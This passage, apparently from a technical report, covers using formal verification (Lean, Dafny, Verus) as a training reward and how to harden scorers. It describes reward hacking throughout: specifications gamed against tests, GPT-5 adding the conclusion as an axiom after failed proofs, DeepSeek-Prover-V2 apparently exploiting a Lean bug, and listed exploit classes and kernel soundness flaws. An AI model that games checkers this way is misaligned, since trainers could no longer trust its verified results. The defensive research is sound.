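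A function that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name shows the advantage of *SpecRL*'s reward over an all-or-nothing comparison. The reference specification required only that a matching item exist if the answer is "yes", and it rejected two of eight wrong outputs. Training with a *Re:Form*-style reward produced a specification that also required "yes" when the first item matched. It earned full credit because it was stronger than the reference, but it rejected only five of the eight. Under *SpecRL*'s reward, a stronger specification could still earn more, and the model produced the full condition, that the answer is "yes" exactly when some item matches.

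Average gains were smaller. The main evaluation used 232 long programs, with eight attempts at each. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on examples verified 11.2% of them, compared with 14.2% under the *Re:Form*-style reward and 16.8% under *SpecRL*. The share of wrong outputs rejected was 21.4%, 20.0% and 27.0%, respectively, so even the best model let through almost three quarters of them. The gains of 50% and 26% over the first model that the abstract gives for *SpecRL* are relative.

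An experiment with a smaller model shows why the reward needs both the tests and the verification requirement. Without the tests, the share of wrong outputs rejected in single attempts fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the verification requirement, that share rose to 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning because the model had learned to write strict specifications that it could not prove its programs met.

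A model could also game *SpecRL*'s tests directly. For the function that finds the largest element, it could write a specification with only two clauses: the result is 5 if the array is [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and −1 if the array is empty. Both clauses are true of the program. If Dafny could prove them, the specification would reject all four wrong outputs and earn the full reward, but it would guarantee nothing about any other array. *SpecRL* does not report such a case, and the model does not see the tests. But each program has only about 12 tests, which stay the same through 20 passes over the training data.

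Like *Re:Form*, *SpecRL* measures a specification against the existing program. This suits documenting code that already works, but it cannot reveal that the code does the wrong thing, because a specification that precisely describes a bug would score 1.

The danger is greatest when the model writes both the program and the specification. Asked for a sorting function, it could write one that always returns an empty list, and a specification that says the result is always empty. The two would match exactly. Zeng and colleagues saw a milder form of this on newly composed programming problems. GPT-5 produced matching pairs for 2.65% of them, the highest rate among the three commercial models compared, but often by simplifying the program until it no longer did what the problem asked. So at least some tests have to come from the original task, not from the model's own code.

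### A study that found little gaming

Kim and colleagues looked for similar behaviour without training the models and found little. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, each with premises in English and a conclusion to judge. The models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove or refute the theorem. Lean checks only the proof, so a model could pass the check by adding a convenient axiom. The researchers counted a mistranslation as gaming only if it allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not have.

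When the models wrote the translation and proof together, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the files, and the researchers found no systematic gaming. The models usually reported failure when they had no proof. When they weren't instructed to reach a particular answer, they answered "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right.

The researchers also hinted to the models that a literal translation might not be enough. With the hint, 35% of the wrong answers they examined had an unfaithful translation, compared with 16% without it, but these percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases.

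Splitting the work into two stages exposed more problems. The model first wrote the axioms and theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed further, the new axiom was the conclusion. GPT-5 tended to do this after earlier proof attempts failed. Comparing the two files revealed it immediately.

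DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated them in the first stage. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to test was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Comparing the stages could not catch the error, because both contained the same faulty axiom, and a model acting as judge missed it too.

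These results are compatible with the training experiments, because Kim and colleagues did not train the models. The models received no reward for inventing an axiom, and their instructions always allowed them to report failure. In *Re:Form*, an empty specification that verified received a higher reward than a serious one that didn't, and every update reinforced the difference. The experiment with overwritable tests, described earlier, showed that training can turn a very rare exploit into the usual answer. A low rate of gaming before such training is therefore poor evidence of what a model will do once gaming is rewarded.

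The detection methods also differ. *Re:Form* compared every specification with a reference, whereas Kim and colleagues mostly examined wrong answers and other warning signs. They checked only a sample of the right answers, so they could have missed an unfaithful translation that led to one.

### How well models write specifications

Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark measures how well agents write specifications. An agent receives a contest problem in English and must write the precondition and postcondition in Verus, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes. It sees three sample tests, all showing correct behaviour. A specification counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test.

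| Model | Correct specifications |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% |

These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones have replaced them. Many failures by the three lowest-scoring models were syntax errors, which a trainer would notice immediately. Specifications that compile but are wrong are more dangerous, and the stronger models wrote those too. Some of these specifications accepted a suboptimal rectangle when the problem asked for the best one.

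A model can solve a problem in code and still specify it incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems that GPT-5.3 Codex had specified incorrectly and asked it to solve them in ordinary Python. It solved 153. Verus is much less familiar to the model than Python, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, a trainer who lets such a model write the specifications should expect a substantial share to be faulty, even on tasks the model can solve.

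### Are these just unit tests again?

A sceptic can object that this is circular. Unit tests were faulted because a finite list of tests cannot establish correctness, and the trainer now uses such lists to check the specification. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their tests cannot rule out every error, and *SpecRL* concedes the same. No method removes this limit, because only people can decide what the program should do.

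Testing a specification is still easier than testing a program. A program can contain a special case for a single input, but a short specification usually applies the same few clauses to every input, so a missing clause tends to show up often. Suppose one wrong pair in five would expose the missing permutation condition. Then 30 such pairs, chosen independently, would all miss it with probability $0.8^{30}$, or about 1 in 800. But some faults, such as ignoring the limits of machine arithmetic, would rarely show up.

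A specification can also be checked without tests. A person can read a two-line specification more reliably than the thousands of programs a model submits, and a proof can establish that the specification allows only one output for each input. Repairing one specification corrects the reward for every later submission to that task.

Testing a specification and freezing it before training helps most, because the model then never earns anything for passing those tests. During training, the model can still find a fault that the tests missed, but it is not rewarded for producing faulty specifications that pass them.

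This advantage disappears when the model writes the specification and the tests determine its reward, as in *SpecRL*. The model can then learn to exploit the tests, as it can with any unit-test suite, so they need the same protections. The trainer can draw new wrong outputs during training and keep another set, made by a different method, out of the reward. If the model's specifications reject more of the wrong outputs used in the reward but no more of the held-out ones, the model is learning the tests.

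## Setting up the checker against dishonest submissions

Even a well-tested specification protects the reward only if the scoring software checks every submission against it. The simplest scorer runs Lean on the model's file and gives the reward if the file compiles without errors. This check is too weak for training. Lean's manual classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with code written to mislead.

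### Why a file that compiles is not enough

A Lean file can run its own code while Lean is checking it. Users write tactics and other extensions in Lean itself, and a file can define new ones and use them immediately. This code can do whatever the user's account can do, including changing other files on the machine.

A submission can therefore compile without proving the required theorem. The scorer has to exclude at least these classes of submission:

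- files with gaps, where the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a proof and Lean only gives a warning
- files that declare extra axioms
- files that change what notation means, so that the theorem looks the same but states something else
- files whose code adds a theorem to Lean's records without a kernel check, or makes the required theorem disappear from them
- proofs that rely on a calculation by compiled code, which the kernel takes on trust
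- files that alter the trusted statement or the scoring software during compilation

Most of these don't need a bug in the kernel. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), a forum discussion, shows that a theorem that looks false because its notation has been changed passes an ordinary build, a check of the axioms Lean lists for it, and the rechecking tool lean4checker.

Banning suspicious words is a common but weak defence. Rute mentions that AI developers are occasionally surprised that `sorry` has synonyms. Examining the finished proof is more reliable, because Lean turns every gap into an axiom there, however the author wrote it. Hatfield (2026) announced a benchmark that rejected 19 banned words and printed each proof's axioms, and another forum member replied that the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs was a tool called Comparator.

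### Comparator's settings

The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, built Comparator for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. It compares a trusted "challenge" file with an untrusted "solution" file. For the sorting task, the challenge would contain the definitions of $\mathrm{Sorted}$ and $\mathrm{Perm}$, an empty slot for the sorting function, and the theorem that the function meets both conditions, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model's solution would repeat the theorem and supply the function and the proof.

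Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, describes a short configuration file. Its fields could be set like this for sorting:

| Field | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `challenge_module` | `Challenge` | Names the trusted file |
| `solution_module` | `Solution` | Names the model's file |
| `theorem_names` | `sort_correct` | Lists the theorems to prove |
| `definition_names` | `sort` | Lists the definitions that the model may fill in |
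| `permitted_axioms` | `propext`, `Quot.sound`, `Classical.choice` | Lists the only axioms a proof may use |
| `enable_nanoda` | `true` | Adds a second kernel |

The three permitted axioms are standard in Lean, and much of its mathematics library, Mathlib, depends on them. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes objects that count as equivalent equal once they are grouped together. `Classical.choice` provides an element of any collection known to be non-empty, without specifying which one. A gap in a proof adds the axiom `sorryAx`, and relying on compiled code also adds an axiom, so permitting only these three excludes both.

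### The pipeline in order

1. **Fix the statement.** The trainer writes the challenge and controls everything it imports, as well as the project's build settings. Nobody should compile the solution on the same machine beforehand without protection, because it could alter the challenge.
2. **Build in a sandbox.** Comparator compiles the solution inside landrun, a Linux sandbox. The build can read the file system but can write only to the project's build folder and to the system's device files.
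3. **Export the proof as data.** A separate program, also in a sandbox, writes the compiled proof out as text. Compiled Lean files contain memory addresses that a program follows without checking them, so a malformed file could take over the program that loads it.
4. **Compare the statements.** Comparator checks that the theorem is the same in both exports, along with every definition it uses directly or indirectly. This catches a redefined $\mathrm{Perm}$ and changed notation.
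5. **Check the axioms.** Comparator rejects the solution if a required theorem depends on any axiom outside the permitted list.
6. **Recheck the proof.** Comparator passes the exported declarations to Lean's kernel in a process that has never run the model's code. With the last field switched on, it also calls nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

The export also protects against a theorem that vanishes, as in the DeepSeek case. Henrik Böving, who develops Comparator, explains in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) that Comparator looks for the theorem in the exported proof, so it does not matter whether Lean reported an error. The scorer should likewise give the reward only for an explicit acceptance from outside the sandbox, and score a crash, a timeout or a missing result as 0. Whether an attempt to tamper should score below 0 is a choice in the reward's design.

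With nanoda switched on, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. Reservoir also warns against running Comparator as a privileged user and gives a launch command that works around a known weakness in landrun. A trainer who doubts the sandbox can build each solution on a disposable machine and pass only the result to the checking machine.

The challenge also needs an audit, because Comparator would enforce a flawed statement as written. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checkers on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, which produced 4,833 findings. They could mechanically certify 398 of these, including vacuous theorems and unsound axioms.

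### A valid proof without a usable program

In code tasks, unlike pure theorem tasks, the model fills in the definition of the program as well as the proof. Comparator checks the name, type, axioms and a few technical markers of each such definition. According to Reservoir, many tasks of this form can be gamed, and another verifier, possibly a person, must always look at the definition.

In the sorting task, the theorem rules out a function that returns wrong lists. But `Classical.choice` allows a definition that amounts to "some list that is in order and is a permutation of the input". Such a list always exists, so the proof is valid, yet the definition contains no instructions a computer could run. Removing the axiom from the permitted list would exclude such definitions, but it would also make much of Mathlib unusable.

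Lean also has annotations that make the compiler run different code from the code in the proof. Lean's own libraries use them for speed. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss points out that Lean does not track these replacements the way it tracks axioms, and that he would not trust a proof about a program's behaviour in an adversarial setting. GasStationManager bans the relevant keywords in submitted source code. A trainer should also ban them, then compile the program and run it on some inputs under a time limit. These tests only have to show that there is a working program and that it behaves like the proved definition, not that the function sorts correctly.

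### What lean4checker and SafeVerify cover

Before Comparator, users relied on two simpler tools. lean4checker reads the compiled files and rechecks their declarations with the kernel. It doesn't check for a required theorem, so it would accept a file that lacks it. GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify to fill this gap. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool compares a compiled target file with a compiled submission and allows only the three standard axioms. It rechecks the submission's own contents but not its imports, and it leaves sandboxing to the user.

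| Problem in the submission | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration that bypassed the kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A missing or altered theorem | No | Yes | Yes |
| A gap or an extra axiom | No | Yes | Yes |
| A faulty declaration in an imported file | With the `--fresh` option | No | Yes |
| Harmful code that runs during the build | No | No | Yes, if the sandbox holds |
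| A malformed compiled file | No | No | Yes |
| A bug in the official kernel | No | No | Only if the second kernel rejects the proof |

SafeVerify is still a large improvement over a plain build, and PutnamBench, a benchmark of competition mathematics, has used it to check some leaderboard entries. Its trust in imports does little harm if each submission is a single file and the trainer supplies the libraries. It has had other weaknesses, though. In a discussion of the Lean Kernel Arena, Rute mentioned that James Hanson had recently found attacks that affected SafeVerify but not Comparator.

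### Dafny and Verus

Dafny and Verus do not produce a proof that a scorer could export and recheck, so the defence has to come before the verifier runs. The trainer should freeze everything that gives the specification its meaning:

- the function's name and type, and its preconditions and postconditions
- the clauses about termination and about what the program may read or change
- every definition that the specification uses
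- the libraries, the versions of the verifier and solver, and the command-line options

If the scorer compares only the preconditions and postconditions with the originals, as Tan's first run did, a model could leave them alone and change a definition they depend on. The scorer can avoid the comparison by assembling the final file itself, taking the specification from a trusted copy and only the program's body, loop invariants and any helper lemmas from the model. It should parse the model's parts and accept only permitted kinds of statement, because pasting in raw text could let the model add its own declarations.

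Both languages also have escape hatches, which tell the verifier to accept an obligation without proving it. Programmers need them for unfinished work and for calling outside code. A scorer has to reject these kinds:

- statements that tell the verifier to assume a condition
- functions and lemmas that have a contract but no verified body
- annotations that exclude part of the file from verification
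- run-time checks, if the verifier treats the checked condition as true from then on
- permission for a loop or a recursive function to run forever

The last kind is easy to overlook. A postcondition applies only to a result the program returns, so a function that never returns satisfies every postcondition. Dafny's audit command lists many assumptions of these kinds, so it is a useful second check on the scorer's own parser.

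The sandbox is still necessary because Verus works on Rust code, and Rust projects can contain macros and build scripts that run during compilation. Even if a trainer bans both and accepts only a single source file, the parser, verifier and solver still process text that the model wrote.

The solver belongs to the trusted base because nothing checks its answer. A bug in Z3, or in the translation from the programming language to Z3's input, can therefore let a wrong program earn the reward. Running a second solver on the same input would guard against many bugs in Z3 but not against a faulty translation. Limiting the solver by steps instead of seconds is also better, because the verdict then doesn't depend on how busy the machine is.

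### The Lean Kernel Arena and the choice of a second checker

Lean can export proofs, which makes it much easier to check them with a second checker. The Lean Kernel Arena, the competition for proof checkers described earlier, ranks its entries first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed on Mathlib. A checker may decline a test that needs a feature it lacks, and the Arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declined tests.

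These tests are needed because neither a checker's description of itself nor its speed reliably shows whether it will reject invalid proofs. *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, the Arena's page on one entry, calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker accepted two of the 97 invalid proofs. Another checker, rpylean, checks all of Mathlib in about a minute and a half but accepted four.

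The listed checkers are less diverse than their number suggests. *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes an experimental variant of nanoda in which Claude wrote all the changes. *Checker "lean4lean"* says that Carneiro's checker derives directly from the official C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

The Arena also has 30 corner cases with no assigned correct answer. Comparing two checkers' results on these cases gives a rough indication of how independent the checkers are. nanobruijn gives the same result as nanoda on all 30. The official kernel finishes 28 of them, and differs from lean4lean on 3, from nanoda on 5, and from the fastest entry, nano-lean, on 11. Some of these differences are deliberate design choices, so the counts do not measure how likely two checkers are to share a bug.

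Nanoda is the practical choice for a trainer using Comparator, because Comparator already supports it and nanoda accepted none of the invalid proofs. *Checker "nanoda"* notes that the Arena does not distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures, so some of the 97 may be crashes, but a scorer gives no reward in either case. Agreement between the two kernels is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but not a guarantee. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that one false proof passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda because of two unrelated bugs.

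### Time and memory

In October 2025, Böving measured about 20 seconds for one Comparator check on a single processor core, with Mathlib already built. At that speed, the 200,000 checks in Tan's first run would take about 1,100 core-hours, or 17 hours on 64 cores. Böving considered Comparator too slow for training and guessed that a check would have to take a second or less. Jannis Limperg added in the same discussion that expensive graphics processors sit idle until the checks finish.

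Checking all of Mathlib takes much longer. The Lean Kernel Arena lists 33.7 minutes of processor time and 9.9 GB of memory for the official kernel, 16.0 minutes and 5.9 GB for nanoda, and 63 seconds and 5.0 GB for nano-lean. Comparator avoids most of this work because it exports only the required theorems and their dependencies. Small proofs in the Arena need about 100 MB of memory with the official kernel.

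A trainer can save time by trusting Mathlib's theorems instead of rechecking their proofs for every submission. Böving described how to do this but did not want it in the official tool because it would make the meaning of a pass less clear. Another option is a faster checker such as Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, which took 160 milliseconds on a trivial theorem in an example from its documentation. However, it assumes that the Lean environment behaves correctly, and its documentation refers users with untrusted code to stricter tools.

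Rute suggests using a fast tool for training and the slow one for final results. The model could then learn a trick that only the slow tool would catch, and training would reinforce it until someone noticed. It is safer to run the fast check on every submission, and Comparator on those that pass, before the trainer updates the model. If 20% pass, the full checks in the example above take about 220 core-hours instead of 1,100. The fast check also has to run in a sandbox, because it compiles the model's file.

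### False rejections

Comparator requires the two statements to match exactly in Lean's internal form, so it rejects a theorem with the same meaning but a different form. A looser method simplifies both statements by computation before comparing them. Axiom Math offers both methods and notes that the exact one is faster but may very rarely reject a valid proof.

Looser matching can still cause false rejections. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), Thomas Zhu reports that the team behind the theorem-proving model Seed-Prover used it for final results and still had a few. Some occurred because a standard line added above the theorem had changed how Lean interpreted the statement. The team inspected these cases by hand and found no hacks, but nobody can do that for every rejection during training.

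Adding kernels can also cause false rejections. lean4lean rejected 7 of the Arena's 150 valid proofs and nanoda declined 2, so a scorer that requires every kernel to agree will sometimes give a valid proof 0. Some valid proofs also fail because they use a tactic that relies on compiled code.

Most mismatches can be avoided if the model never has to reproduce the statement. Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a benchmark scored by Comparator, gives solvers a submission file and a folder for helper files. Another file connects their theorem to the trusted statement, and solvers are not allowed to edit it in normal use. The benchmark also pins Comparator, the sandbox and the export program to exact versions, because different Lean versions can make the export fail even when the proof is valid.

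A broken installation would give every submission 0, so Lean Eval includes a command that runs the whole pipeline on a trivial problem called `two_plus_two`. A trainer should likewise run the pipeline on a correct solution to each kind of task and a harmless example of each kind of submission the scorer should reject.

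## When the proof checker itself is wrong

A scorer can follow every step of that procedure and still reward a false proof if the checking software has a bug. The bug may be in the kernel, in the front end, which reads a file and reports errors, or in the runtime, the compiled support code that manages memory and large numbers for every Lean program, including the kernel. People who look for bugs usually report them, but a model that happens to exploit one during training receives the reward without reporting the bug.

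### DeepSeek-Prover-V2's unfinished proofs

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the best-documented case of a model apparently finding such a bug in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it at the end of April 2025 to prove theorems in Lean, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. It had solved a record 49 problems on PutnamBench, and Jiang (2025) started a forum thread about the result, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*. A day later, Wang Jingting pointed out in the thread that two sample proofs in DeepSeek's paper didn't seem to prove anything. At the hard step, each proof called a command that searches Lean's library for a lemma that would complete the step.

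When that search fails, the command leaves a gap in the proof, and Lean is supposed to warn about it. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, the warning disappeared if the proof also had a certain unrelated feature. Lean then dropped the unfinished theorem without reporting an error, so the kernel never checked it. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, traces the bug to Lean's front end and says newer versions had already fixed it.

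DeepSeek's own software was also at fault. Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous version of the model, explained in the thread that its scorer relied on Lean's warning messages, and he expected that the new version did the same. A file without warnings therefore counted as a proof. Listing the theorem's axioms would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist.

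The bug affected fewer published results than the forum members first feared. DeepSeek had released 439 solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics. One member, RexWang, reported that 438 passed an axiom check and the other relied on the bug. That problem was in the validation set, so the published test score of 88.9% did not change.

The other two known cases were the smaller model's Putnam proofs in the paper. Rute wrote of "at least three" faulty proofs on 5 May 2025, when DeepSeek had not yet published its other Putnam solutions. He thought more were likely because, according to the paper, the smaller model often used the feature that hid the warning. DeepSeek had presented this as a skill the model had discovered, but Thomas Zhu commented that it was more like "discovering the skill to exploit a bug in the proving environment".

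Zhu at first thought the combination was a coincidence. He changed his mind when he saw that the smaller model used the feature for no mathematical reason and that the feature silenced the warning. The evidence that training reinforced the trick is still circumstantial, since it comes from finished proofs, not training logs. A model that had fully learned the trick could have used it on every problem. Leni Aniva guessed that training had not gone on long enough for that.

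While investigating, Zhu found a second front-end bug in Lean 4.19.0, then the newest version. The command that lists axioms could report none for a theorem whose proof had a gap, although Lean did print an error when it compiled the file. The earlier bug produced no error but did show up in the axiom list, so a scorer needed to check both errors and axioms to catch both bugs.

### Searching for flaws on purpose

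By 2026, people were using AI models to look for flaws in proof checkers. They usually try to prove falsehood, a statement that is false by definition, because every other statement follows from it. In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for such proofs and found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Such flaws also turn up without AI. The public bug tracker for Agda, another proof assistant, has a label for them with more than 70 closed entries.

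A flaw in Lean's runtime became public the following month. In a Hacker News discussion started by bumbledraven (2026), a commenter quotes the finder's conclusion that two bugs in a verified program were both outside what its proofs covered. One came from a missing specification, and the other was a memory error in the runtime, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

Lean's clean record in the March search turned out to be weak evidence. *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), the release notes for 22 July, reports that Patrick Hulin found a kernel flaw with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A submission could use the flaw to get any statement accepted, but only if its own code ran in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was not affected because it checks the exported proof in a separate process. The flaw gave an attacker nothing new, since code that shares a process with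 the kernel also has simpler ways to cheat.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July, three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar had produced the file with AI assistance, around the time his company launched. The company uses Candle, a verified proof checker that he co-wrote.

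The file contained no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel converts certain nested data types into simpler ones before checking them. The conversion could drop part of a definition, which the kernel then never checked. De Moura calls this a programming mistake rather than a fault in Lean's logic. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of falsehood and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

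This flaw was more serious than Hulin's because the faulty definition survives the export. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore warns that an attacker could exploit it even through Comparator. Nanoda, a second kernel that should have been the safeguard, did check the part of Kumar's file that the official kernel skipped. But a week-old version of nanoda had an unrelated gap, and that part of the file happened to contain something this version wrongly accepted.

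Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that both bugs came to light that month because models able to find them had become available. If the model had seen the report, an outdated second kernel offers little protection, since a model that can read bug reports can learn that kernel's known bugs. De Moura advises users to keep both kernels current. On 20 August, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) registered the Lean kernel bug as a security vulnerability in the public catalogue that also lists flaws in browsers and operating systems.

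### August and September 2026

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then examined the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. It found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. *Lean 4.33.0* (10 August 2026), in the Lean Language Reference, lists five definite soundness flaws, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Only two of them could mislead someone who used Comparator with the official kernel alone.

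Selsam and OpenAI's internal models soon found three more routes to a proof of falsehood. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) gives the fixes, released on 21 August:

| Layer | What went wrong | Effect on other kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The way it stored earlier comparisons made a result depend on the order of the comparisons | Nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| Kernel | A test for whether something is a logical statement returned "no" when it should have raised an error | Nanoda accepted the false proof, while lean4lean probably does not have the bug |
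| Runtime | A counter that tracks the use of an object in memory could overflow | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were not affected |

The release also requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, because old versions can give wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux builds had included one of those old versions.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) attributes the three discoveries to adversarial testing with AI. It adds that they matter only for people who check proofs from an untrusted source, which is what a trainer does. Some outsiders wonder whether OpenAI was looking for all the bugs it found or whether some first appeared as reward hacking during training, and no public information settles this.

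In September, a flaw outside Lean's kernel attracted attention because it allowed a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough for a screenshot. The security company Trail of Bits found the flaw while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, according to its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. For one extreme input, a function that extracts part of a text had a different result when compiled than under its logical definition. Lean can prove facts by running compiled code, so it could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that, any other statement.

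Such a proof depends on an extra axiom, so a scorer that permits only the three standard axioms would have rejected it even before Lean's developers knew about the flaw. The developers fixed the most urgent part, a memory-safety problem, about three hours after the report, and the remaining mismatch took five days.

### How much a second kernel helps

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for seven soundness flaws in the kernel and one in the runtime. At the bug rate of early web browsers, mentioned earlier, we would have expected only about three in the kernel, although nobody examined those browsers with tools like OpenAI's.

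A trainer who runs two kernels needs to know how often a false proof that fools one also fools the other:

$$P(\text{both accept}) = P(\text{official accepts}) \times P(\text{nanoda accepts} \mid \text{official accepts})$$

If the kernels' mistakes were independent, the last factor would be tiny. Public records show how nanoda handled seven of the eight flaws, and it shared one of them, the flaw in the test for logical statements. That puts the factor at roughly one in seven. The estimate is shaky because it rests on only seven cases and because people were attacking the official kernel, not nanoda. It still suggests that a second kernel blocks most such flaws, but that the remaining risk is too large for a trainer to ignore.

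The shared flaw is more worrying than the Collatz disproof, which needed two separate bugs and would have failed against an updated nanoda. The shared flaw alone could get a false proof past current versions of both kernels, so a scorer that ran Comparator with nanoda switched on could have accepted one until the August fix.

Lean's quick repairs count in its favour, as does the ability to apply them to old results. A trainer who has kept the exported proofs can recheck them with a repaired kernel and find the rewards given for false proofs. But rechecking cannot undo the training updates that followed those rewards. The trainer would have to return to a copy of the model saved before the first false proof, so it is worth saving copies during training and rechecking the proofs after every kernel fix.

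This only works once somebody knows about the flaw. An outsider found the DeepSeek trick by trying the model and reading two proofs in an appendix. If DeepSeek had chosen two other examples, the trick might have stayed hidden longer. A kernel flaw would be harder to spot, because the theorem would be present and its list of axioms would look normal.

The incidents are also little evidence in favour of Dafny and Verus. Lean's list of known flaws is long partly because OpenAI and others searched so hard for them, and a shorter list for another verifier could just mean that fewer people have tried to break it.

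### How much belongs in a kernel

The Collatz affair revived an old dispute about the design of proof assistants. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that the trouble comes from storing proofs as objects that can be rechecked. Systems in the LCF tradition don't need to store proofs, because their protected data type for theorems already prevents invalid steps. In his view, only systems that store proofs seem to need so much built into the kernel, and more code there means more places for mistakes.

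Paulson writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker detected a soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. He compares a stored proof to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case the first one breaks down. Towing the spare eventually causes the breakdown, and the spare doesn't work either.

Lean's kernel handles nested data types directly, and the fault was in that code, which supports part of this argument. Isabelle/HOL, in the LCF tradition, builds such types from simpler notions by ordinary proof, so a mistake in the code that builds them normally produces an error message instead of a false theorem. Paulson prefers this approach to postulating the types, but he acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and that a very serious new one could appear any day.

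Paulson's point about independent checkers has held up less well. Two days after his post, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all of the first group of mistakes that Selsam had found. Paulson could reply that Selsam found those mistakes by searching for them, and that nanoda only confirmed them afterwards. That matters for the history of proof checking but not much for a reward, because a trainer needs the second kernel to reject the false proof when the model submits it, whether or not anyone has already discovered the bug.

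De Moura calls it misguided to restrict metaprogramming, the ability of a Lean file to run code that extends Lean. Some people had proposed the restriction because the Collatz exploit depended on metaprogramming, but an attacker could bypass the front end entirely by writing compiled files directly or altering memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input by itself, in its own process, and stored proofs make that separation possible.

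For a training reward, de Moura's argument is stronger, because the verdict is reliable only if the scorer first separates the proof from the model's code. Paulson's advice to keep the kernel small is compatible with this, and Lean's developers have made some progress towards it. Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models translates Lean's complicated data types into simpler forms, and it caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the first flaw in the table.

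In an earlier essay, Paulson also recommended proofs that people can read, with the intermediate claims written out. Readers can spot a wrong definition in such a proof because the steps don't follow the reasoning they expect. Trainers can't read every submission, but reading a small random sample would give them a chance of catching a trick like DeepSeek's.

### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, Max von Hippel, who has a background in formal methods and cybersecurity, bet $256 that a false Lean proof would fool experts within a year. Someone at the Mathlib Initiative who writes and reviews code that extends Lean bet against him. The loser pays a charity that the winner chooses.

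Von Hippel wins if someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof of a supposedly significant result, the proof passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, but nobody finds the flaw for 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the formal statement.

Von Hippel argues that theorem proving is an ideal subject for reinforcement learning and that investors are paying for it, but that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. His security work has also taught him that creative attacks get around assumptions nobody thought to question. Rowhammer, for example, changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing the cells next to it. Reviewers, including Claude, recognized that the Collatz disproof was false, but he expects a later false proof to get past similar review.

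The metaprogrammer agrees with much of this and expects both more soundness bugs and models that exploit them, but doubts that an exploit could stay hidden for long once experts started looking. Lean lets them inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel tends to fail another check. For example, if someone prints the faulty definition from the Collatz file as ordinary source code and reads it back in, Lean reports an error before the kernel is involved. Code that interferes with Lean also has to call a limited set of distinctive functions, which reviewers can search for. The exported proof is inert data, so experts can examine it safely.

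The metaprogrammer concedes that volume is the weak point in this defence. People can audit a short file well, but a model can hide a small exploit in a hundred million lines. The metaprogrammer also admits to having thought less about mistakes in the formal statement, and such mistakes would support von Hippel's argument too.

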